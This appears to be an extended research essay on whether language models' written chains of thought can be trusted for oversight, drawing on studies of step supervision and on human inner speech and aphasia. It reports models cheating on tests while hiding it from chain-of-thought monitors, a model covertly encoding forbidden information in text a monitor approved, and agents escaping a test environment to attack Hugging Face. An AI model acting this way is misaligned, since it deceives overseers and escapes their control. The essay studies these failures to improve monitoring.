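OpenAI has begun to combine the two approaches. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a review of Astra's system card, had criticized the company for having no promising alternative to reading chains and using no other methods that look inside the model. By October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI was first using probes to look for patterns in a model's internal activity, then having other models read its reasoning and tool use. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already knew about, and the report doesn't separate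 the contribution of the probes from that of the written reasoning.

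## What rewarding written steps does to those steps

In step supervision, the method that the argument about readable reasoning was meant to support, a supervisor judges the steps in a model's chain of thought and developers train the model on those judgments. This training can change the steps, whereas only reading them does not. The method works well if the written steps are the reasoning behind the answer. But the reward depends on how the steps look, and a model can make them look better without reasoning any better.

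Suppose a model can solve 40% of its programming tasks honestly, but can pass the automatic tests on 90% of them with a trick. Each pass earns 1 point, and a monitor deducts 1 point whenever the model writes that it is going to cheat. With these invented numbers, honest work earns an average of 0.4 points per task, open cheating earns −0.1, and silent cheating earns 0.9. The penalty makes open cheating the worst choice, but silent cheating still earns more than honest work.

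### Early experiments in mathematics

The first experiments with step rewards used mathematics, where people can check each line. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on school word problems. One version was given five worked examples in its prompt and otherwise learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions. The two versions got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%.

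Their written steps differed more. People checked the steps behind correct answers and found a fault in 19.8% of the first version's answers and 11.4% of the second's. When a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) chose among 96 attempts, the first version's rate fell to 12.4%. A model that had learned from human solutions and then from rewards for individual steps had a rate of 3.8%. These rates are rough because the checkers often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both checkers had to find a fault, and 31.7% if one was enough.

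Outcome supervision fully rewards a faulty solution if its final answer is correct. In one such solution, the model worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied to get the correct 12 masks for two days.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution, so a solution with three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.405. A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and the highest-scoring one was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent exam questions, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with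 63.8% for one trained on final answers.

Lightman and colleagues claimed that step supervision is also more likely to produce interpretable reasoning, since it encourages a process that people endorse. Their experiment couldn't test this, because they used the verdicts on steps to train only the reward model. They never trained the model that wrote the solutions to score well with the reward model, so it could not learn which steps scored highly.

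Uesato and colleagues trained the model that wrote the solutions on step scores, but their checkers judged only whether the steps were correct. They warned that a written solution might not reflect the model's internal reasoning. They also expected mathematics to be a favourable case, because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In other tasks, a bad step may help the model score well, as when it manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

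### When the reward changes the wording

Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to catch cheating in o3-mini's chains of thought, also studied the effect of making such a monitor's verdict part of the reward. Penalising bad intentions in the chain of thought reduced mentions of them more than it reduced the bad behaviour, as we would expect from the invented numbers above. This leaves the supervisor worse off than before, because some of the cheating continues and is no longer visible in the chain.

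Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't fully protect it either. Drori and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding only a model's outputs also changed its chain. Korbak and colleagues had suggested that this could happen because the same weights produce both, so training that makes answers look good can carry over to the reasoning. Order may also matter, because the model writes its chain before its output. A model that has just written "I will skip the tests" is presumably more likely to admit in its report that it skipped them. If developers reward reports without such admissions, they also favour chains that never mention skipping tests.

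People who rate answers can add the same pressure without meaning to. If they can see the chain, their opinion of it may affect their ratings. Training a reward model on those ratings then carries that preference into training runs in which nothing reads the chain.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a setup in which a model could pass information from one step to the next only through readable text. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

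The researchers trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding both the rewriting and the decision. It learned to avoid the monitor's penalty almost entirely, yet it scored higher than should be possible without knowing the nationality. When they changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, so information about nationality had passed through text that the monitor had read in full and accepted.

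The penalty may not have caused this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still didn't mention it and passed it on covertly. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The reward for correct decisions was apparently enough to produce a code. Roger had limited his case for plain reasoning to models that mainly imitate people because of this possibility.

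### What necessity still secures

If a model can't do a task without writing, training pressure can change its wording but can't remove the information the task needs. A penalty on colour names could push the model that tracks five cups to write "walrus" instead, but it would lose track of the cups if it wrote nothing.

Supervisors benefit when a model needs its written reasoning. A penalty can remove reasoning that the model writes only out of habit without lowering the model's score, but removing reasoning it needs lowers the score, and developers will notice. The information also stays in the written record, where people can look for it with methods other than reading. Farquhar and colleagues exposed the hidden nationality by changing one detail in the application and observing the decisions.

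How much protection this gives depends on how much information the harmful part of a task requires. A loan decision is one bit, yes or no, and a paragraph can encode it in any choice between two phrases. A plan with thousands of dependent steps requires much more information, so the model would need a code that holds the plan's intermediate results over thousands of tokens while the text still reads like ordinary work. Such a code seems much harder to learn by accident, though the loan experiment has only two steps and can't show how much harder.

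### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

OpenAI says it keeps the chain of thought away from the graders, the models that score attempts during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which OpenAI discovered that some graders had seen the chains. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the error by building a system that detects such exposure automatically and running it on past training. Anthropic made a similar mistake with three models, including Mythos, and exposed their chains in 8% of training episodes.

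OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. Seeing the chain had no easily measured effect on the grades, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused him.

The reviewer's remaining concern is rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and the grader marked down only those, they would make up about 15 in every million attempts, too few to shift the average grade. The model might still learn to leave the wish out, and its monitorability score could stay the same because nothing else in its reasoning would have changed. The reviewer put the chance that the training suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. He couldn't rule it out because companies now do so much reinforcement learning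 that even a tiny fraction of it may be more than nearly all published experiments on the question used.

He also thought companies and campaigners would be wrong to focus too much on this one rule. A small amount of accidental grading may affect the chains less than either rewarding outputs or training on text from earlier models whose chains were already unreliable.

The rule's larger drawback is that it gives up step supervision for training. Most of the benefit in Roger's calculation came from training the model on the plots that the monitor caught, and a company that never grades the chain loses that benefit unless it can correct the model another way. Baker and colleagues' result suggests that much of the benefit was never available, because a corrected model may write about its plots less without plotting less.

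A company can still act on what it reads without rewarding or penalising the text. It can fix a task that a model has learned to cheat on, although Korbak and colleagues warn that, over several training runs, this too may favour models whose chains reveal less. They also suggest returning to an earlier version of a model if its monitorability falls during training. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, so it should notice such a fall. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a monitor also gets more information if it can ask the model follow-up questions and read the chains it writes in reply.

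### Rewarding actions one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues propose to keep step rewards but change how training uses them. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards.

In MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", training favours the action that maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

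In the loan experiment, MONA gave the rewriting step no reward for a correct decision later, so the model had no incentive to slip the nationality into the text. With the same rewards as before, it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, then poor programs. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set that it never saw.

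An overseer can apply this method to visible actions, such as sending an email or changing a file, and leave the chain of thought ungraded. The method then depends much less on the readability premise, because the overseer doesn't need to know the model's real reasons for an action to judge whether it is sensible. Approving actions still rewards outputs, though, so it could affect the chain of thought in the way Drori and colleagues observed.

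Training with MONA misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Top players at first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would have withheld approval. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think the risks don't yet justify losing such strategies.

It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. Overseers can't improve their approval judgements by checking outcomes, either. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed second model finished the loan task, the first model learned to pass the nationality to the second.

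### Training the chain to stay readable

Developers could instead reward the chain for being informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes a reward that doesn't require anyone to list the bad behaviours in advance. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output, and Y some fact about the output, such as whether it cheats. I(O; Z | X) is the number of bits that the chain reveals about the output to someone who already knows the prompt. It splits into two parts:

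I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The first part is what the chain reveals about cheating, and the second is what it reveals about everything else in the output. A supervisor wants the first part to be large, but the reward measures only the total. If training raises the total from 6 bits to 8, both new bits might be about the layout of the program. The proposal assumes that training only adds information about the output, so that no fact becomes harder to predict from the chain and at least one becomes easier. Without that assumption, training could replace the information about cheating with information about something harmless.

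A chain can also score well by revealing the model's output without showing how the model reached it. This can happen when a model simply writes its answer in the chain before giving it. Bakker and Anwar's success with one model shows that training can make chains more informative, but a developer would have to check that the chains had become more informative about the model's reasons.

According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), researchers have proposed many alternative training techniques for keeping reasoning readable but have tested few of them, and any of them might make training less efficient or the model less capable.

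Such training also gives up the protection of leaving the chain alone. Rewarding full sentences and ordinary words would make clear prose weaker evidence of honest reasoning, though it seems less risky than penalizing bad intentions, because a model can earn the reward without hiding what it means to do. The model in the loan experiment wrote fluent, readable summaries, and the researchers only discovered what those summaries concealed by changing the applications.

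## What human inner speech shows about the argument

People often seem to work through hard problems in words, silently or aloud. If hard thinking needs words even in people, it would be less surprising if language models needed them too. Roger used this comparison to support both the difficulty premise and the text premise. He argued that planning takes people very many serial steps, and that human thought seems to advance by picking one thought at a time, much as a model picks tokens.

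### Timing a thought

Roger estimated that each neuron takes a millisecond, so a brain can take 100,000 serial steps in 100 seconds. People need minutes to find a complex deceptive plan, even with billions of neurons working in parallel, so he reckoned that finding one takes more than fifty times as many serial steps as his ceiling of 2,000 layers allows.

The multiplication is right, but a millisecond is on the fast side for a serial step. It is roughly the delay at a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next, and a neuron usually needs longer than that to collect enough signals to fire. Scientific American's *Can Science Illuminate Our Inner Dark Matter?*, an opinion piece, says that a synapse processes about 10 signals a second on average. That works out to a tenth of a second per signal, which is useful as a slow extreme for a serial step. A step can be faster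 than that because a chain of signals runs through many different neurons, and a neuron that seldom fires can still respond quickly.

| Time per serial step | Steps in 100 seconds | Time needed for 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond (Roger's figure) | 100,000 | 2 seconds |
| 10 milliseconds (a guess in between) | 10,000 | 20 seconds |
| 100 milliseconds (the slow extreme) | 1,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

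At the slow extreme, a plan that takes a person three minutes would fit under Roger's ceiling. The middle row is probably closer to the truth, and his conclusion still holds there, but with a margin of five instead of fifty.

The inference is less certain than the arithmetic, because a brain that could take 100,000 steps in 100 seconds may need far fewer to make the plan. A person who spends two minutes planning a surprise party may use most of that time recalling names and considering ideas that don't work. Nobody knows how many neuron firings correspond to one layer of a transformer. Astra's results in mathematics also suggest that human time can be a misleading measure of how many steps a problem needs, since the model seems to solve problems in one pass that take people about half an hour.

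### One thought at a time

Roger described his own thinking as a loop. Intuition supplies a thought, the whole brain gets access to it, and it then influences the next thought. He compared this to a model that picks a token and reads it back. By his figure, if a thought takes 200 milliseconds, a brain has time for about 200 serial steps. That is close to the few hundred matrix multiplications in one pass of GPT-3.

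He also noted that writing out steps had helped models with quantitative problems, which people solve by slow deliberation. He knew of no such success in translation, which he thought the best translators do by intuition.

Roger's thoughts seemed to him to come in discrete units, and he took this as some evidence that choosing one line of reasoning and dropping the rest is useful in itself. That may be so, but the chosen thought could be an image of a chessboard or a memory of a face rather than a sentence. It also spreads through the brain along nerve connections, where nobody else can read it. A model could likewise choose one of several internal vectors and send it back to its first layer, which would give it the advantages Roger described without writing any text.

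### What inner speech might be for

Philosophers disagree about what the "little voice in the head" contributes to thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes three views: that inner speech is a kind of thought, that it helps us think, and that it expresses thoughts. It notes that a person can hold more than one of them.

Keith Frankish, who holds that some inner speech is thought, gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues. She asks herself, "What will it be like?" Her memory supplies earlier parties and the prediction that an annoying colleague called Henry will be there. Saying this to herself gives her a quick sense of how tiresome Henry would be, and she decides to stay at home. Each sentence turns a large question into a smaller one that fast, automatic processes can answer. A chain of thought works in a very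 similar way, with a burst of silent computation between one piece of text and the next. A mind reader who heard only her sentences would follow the decision but wouldn't learn how her memory produced the prediction about Henry.

Ray Jackendoff holds nearly the opposite view, that thought itself is never conscious and the inner voice consists of the sounds that go with it. Jerry Fodor's "language of thought" hypothesis, that people think in an innate mental code and not in English or Japanese, also fits this view. Inner speech would then be a report on thinking that has already happened elsewhere, and a supervisor who read the report would be relying on its accuracy.

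Wade Munroe's position lies between these and is the closest to the argument about transformers. Someone doing a long sum in their head may silently repeat "six" until they need to carry it. On the theory of memory Munroe uses, this repetition preserves only the sound of the word, so the person has to interpret the sound again to get the number back. The word is therefore essential to the calculation. Similarly, a transformer writes "340" and turns the token back into an internal state on the next pass.

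José Luis Bermúdez argues that people need inner speech to think consciously about thoughts, whether their own or other people's. *Bermúdez's view on inner speech* (Bernués and Jorba, 2025) sets out his argument. To examine a thought, a person must hold it in mind consciously, in a form that shows how its parts fit together. Images don't show this. An innate mental code might, but people have no conscious access to it, which leaves only sentences of a natural language. The argument would matter for deception because a scheming model has to consider what its overseers believe. If it applied to models as well as people, the model would have to put some of its scheming into words.

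Bernués and Jorba reply that inner speech often consists of fragments. A person may think "supermarket!" and mean that they need to get there before it closes. Bermúdez accepts that words alone don't determine what a thought is and that unconscious processes supply the rest. But if those processes can complete a full sentence, they can complete a fragment too, and spelling out the structure achieves nothing. If the structure does have to be spelled out, ordinary English is too ambiguous to do it, and people would have to recite something like formal logic to themselves, which hardly anyone does.

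They also cite experiments in which people had to keep talking while they reasoned, which makes inner speech difficult. In 1981, Evans and Brooks asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from premises such as "If it is not a triangle, then it is not red." Those who counted aloud repeatedly did no worse than the others and answered faster. Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus (2011) had adults repeat words they heard while watching silent cartoons and choosing the most plausible ending. Repeating words lowered their scores overall but did not specifically affect their ability to work out what the characters believed.

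These results count against Bermúdez's claim that inner speech is necessary. They provide less evidence about long plans, because each task needs only a few inferences, perhaps no more than the four or five that Astra can make in one pass.

### People who report little inner speech

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies inner experience with a beeper that sounds at random moments. People note what they were experiencing just before the beep and later describe it in a detailed interview. Some report a definite thought that came without words, images or any other symbols. Hurlburt and his colleague Christopher Heavey call this unsymbolized thinking.

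In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) write that the inner speech people report ranges from "near constant to nonexistent", and they propose the name anendophasia for having none. They compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those who reported little were worse at remembering words and at judging whether words rhymed.

The groups did equally well on two other tasks, switching quickly between jobs and telling very similar figures apart (University of Copenhagen, 2024). Some participants with little inner speech said they had tapped with their index finger for one job and their middle finger for the other. Others talked aloud. Bernués and Jorba note that, among participants with little inner speech, only those who did not talk aloud scored lower on the memory and rhyming tasks.

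Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts these differences but argues that nobody has yet shown that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. Both sides had cited findings from Hurlburt's method, and Hurlburt responded in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026) that anendophasia is something people experience, so researchers must first ask whether a description captures the experience faithfully.

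The dispute matters little for the argument about models, because every participant could speak and none of the tasks required long planning. The study does suggest that people can find other ways to keep track of what they are doing when they use little inner speech.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, allows a stronger test because researchers can measure what people do instead of asking what they experience. In the most severe cases, people cannot produce or understand sentences. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko told Scientific American that researchers have to give them test instructions without words.

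Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many cases of people with severe aphasia who could still do mathematics, reason about causes, plan, and work out what someone else believed. Other people have fluent language but impaired reasoning.

Brain scans of healthy people provide further evidence. Researchers first locate each person's language areas by comparing scans taken during a language task and a similar task without language. They then check whether the same areas become active during other kinds of thinking. During mathematics, logic, reading computer code and reasoning about other minds, the language areas are mostly inactive, and other areas are active instead. These scans complement the evidence from patients. A patient might have learned to reason in a new way after a stroke, but that can't explain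 why healthy people also seem not to use their language areas for these tasks.

Kean et al. (2026) tested two people with severe aphasia on logic puzzles. According to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*, participants saw two lists of numbers and had to find the hidden rule that turned one into the other, such as reversing the order or removing every number above a certain value. They then applied the rule to new lists. In a second puzzle, they chose the missing piece of a geometric pattern. Both patients did as well as a control group and could use gestures or a sketch to explain rules they had found. Scans showed no involvement of the language areas when healthy adults looked for a hidden rule or judged an "if-then" argument.

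In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) concluded instead that language supports complex reasoning. They compared 37 people who had aphasia after a stroke with 23 stroke patients who did not have aphasia. When asked to arrange pictures so that they told a story, the group with aphasia averaged 35% and the other group 61%. On a task that requires less reasoning, finding what was missing from a drawing, the averages were 49% and 69%. That difference was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of brain damage.

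Their own figures make that conclusion less secure. The gaps on the two tasks are not very different, at 26 and 20 points. By the test's age norms, 13.5% of the people with aphasia were significantly impaired at arranging pictures, but 18.9% were at finding missing parts, which needs less reasoning. The group with aphasia also had more than four times as much brain damage on average, and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for a difference that large. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that language areas lie close to other areas used in thinking, so a stroke can easily damage both.

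The individual cases seem more informative than these averages. If language were necessary for reasoning, nobody with severe aphasia could reason well. Poor reasoning in many patients is consistent with either view, because their other brain damage could be the cause.

Adults with aphasia used language for decades before they lost it, so language may still be necessary for *learning* to reason. Baldo and colleagues also studied a woman known as Chelsea, who was born with a hearing loss that went untreated and first encountered language at 32. She did well on several visual tasks but badly on those that required reasoning. However, a person without language also misses much of what others learn by being told. Fedorenko and colleagues also cite other people deprived of language who learned mathematics and could reason about causes, though some skills came late. If words help build abilities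 that later work without them, people would resemble the small model that learned to multiply by writing out its working and could then multiply without writing it out.

### What goes wrong when people can't talk to themselves

Making people talk during a task impairs some kinds of thinking, most clearly memory for words. *Differences in Verbal and Visuospatial Forward and Backward Order Recall* describes a combined analysis of 16 experiments in which repeating irrelevant words had very large effects on recall.

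Blocking inner speech also makes it harder to switch between tasks. People are slower when they alternate between two tasks than when they do only one, and *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* reports that the slowdown grows if they have to name the days of the week aloud at the same time. Tapping doesn't have this effect, so the cause is probably the loss of inner speech and not just the burden of doing something extra.

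Dunbar and Sussman found a similar effect in a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. According to *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*, people who had to keep talking were more likely to go on using the old rule when the rule first changed, while people who listened for tones were not.

The result of such an experiment can depend on the comparison task. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes an experiment in which repeating speech, but not a nonverbal task, seemed to stop people from working out what somebody falsely believed. When other researchers used a nonverbal task of similar difficulty, it disrupted performance just as much. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, a 2026 review, finds that the talking tasks also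 vary widely.

The well-controlled effects mostly involve remembering words or which rule currently applies. Inner speech seems to work as a reminder in those tasks, and the participants who tapped different fingers had found a substitute. The philosopher Guy Dove, who thinks Fedorenko and her co-authors go too far, told The New York Times (2024), "You do not need language to have thoughts, but it can be an enhancement." The evidence fits his statement well and weakens any general claim that hard thinking requires words.

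### Why a brain without words is not a transformer without words

An ordinary transformer that can't write out its intermediate steps has to answer after one pass through its layers, which gives it a reason to need words. Brains don't have this reason, because their recurrent connections let later stages of processing send results back to earlier ones. A person with aphasia can therefore work on a puzzle for minutes, using each result in the next step, without putting any of it into language.

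The closest human equivalent of testing a model without chain of thought is asking someone to answer within a fraction of a second. People with aphasia have lost language, but their brains still have other recurrent loops, so their success at puzzles doesn't show that a transformer could solve the same puzzles in one pass.

| | Human brain | Ordinary transformer | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
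| Can a late result return to an earlier stage without words? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What remains without words? | Minutes or hours of connected thought | One pass | As many loops as the design allows |
| Where does it learn to reason? | From perception, action and other people | Mostly from human text | Mostly from human text |

The human evidence is more relevant to models that carry their internal states forward. Brains show that a recurrent system can do demanding reasoning without words. Roger's comparison therefore counts against the text premise, because the one example of general intelligence available to him does not depend on text. The example doesn't show that developers can train such models at a competitive cost. Unlike a brain, a recurrent model also learned most of what it knows from text, which gives it a reason to use words (see the last row of the table). And a model that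 repeats its layers two or four times can do much less silent thinking than a person can in several minutes.

### When people describe their own reasoning

People can also be wrong about why they reached a conclusion, even when they can state their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. Models leave out influences on their answers in much the same way.

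Watching a thought as it happens may not solve the problem. According to Scientific American, William James compared introspection to seizing a spinning top to catch its motion.

Roger used another human example to explain why rewards might make a model's thoughts less readable. He imagined an adult who had to deceive a group of five-year-olds who could read minds. The children would notice any conscious plan, so Roger bet that an adult who succeeded would do it through self-deception. He suggested that people learn to deceive themselves because believing their own excuses lets them lie more convincingly and with less effort.
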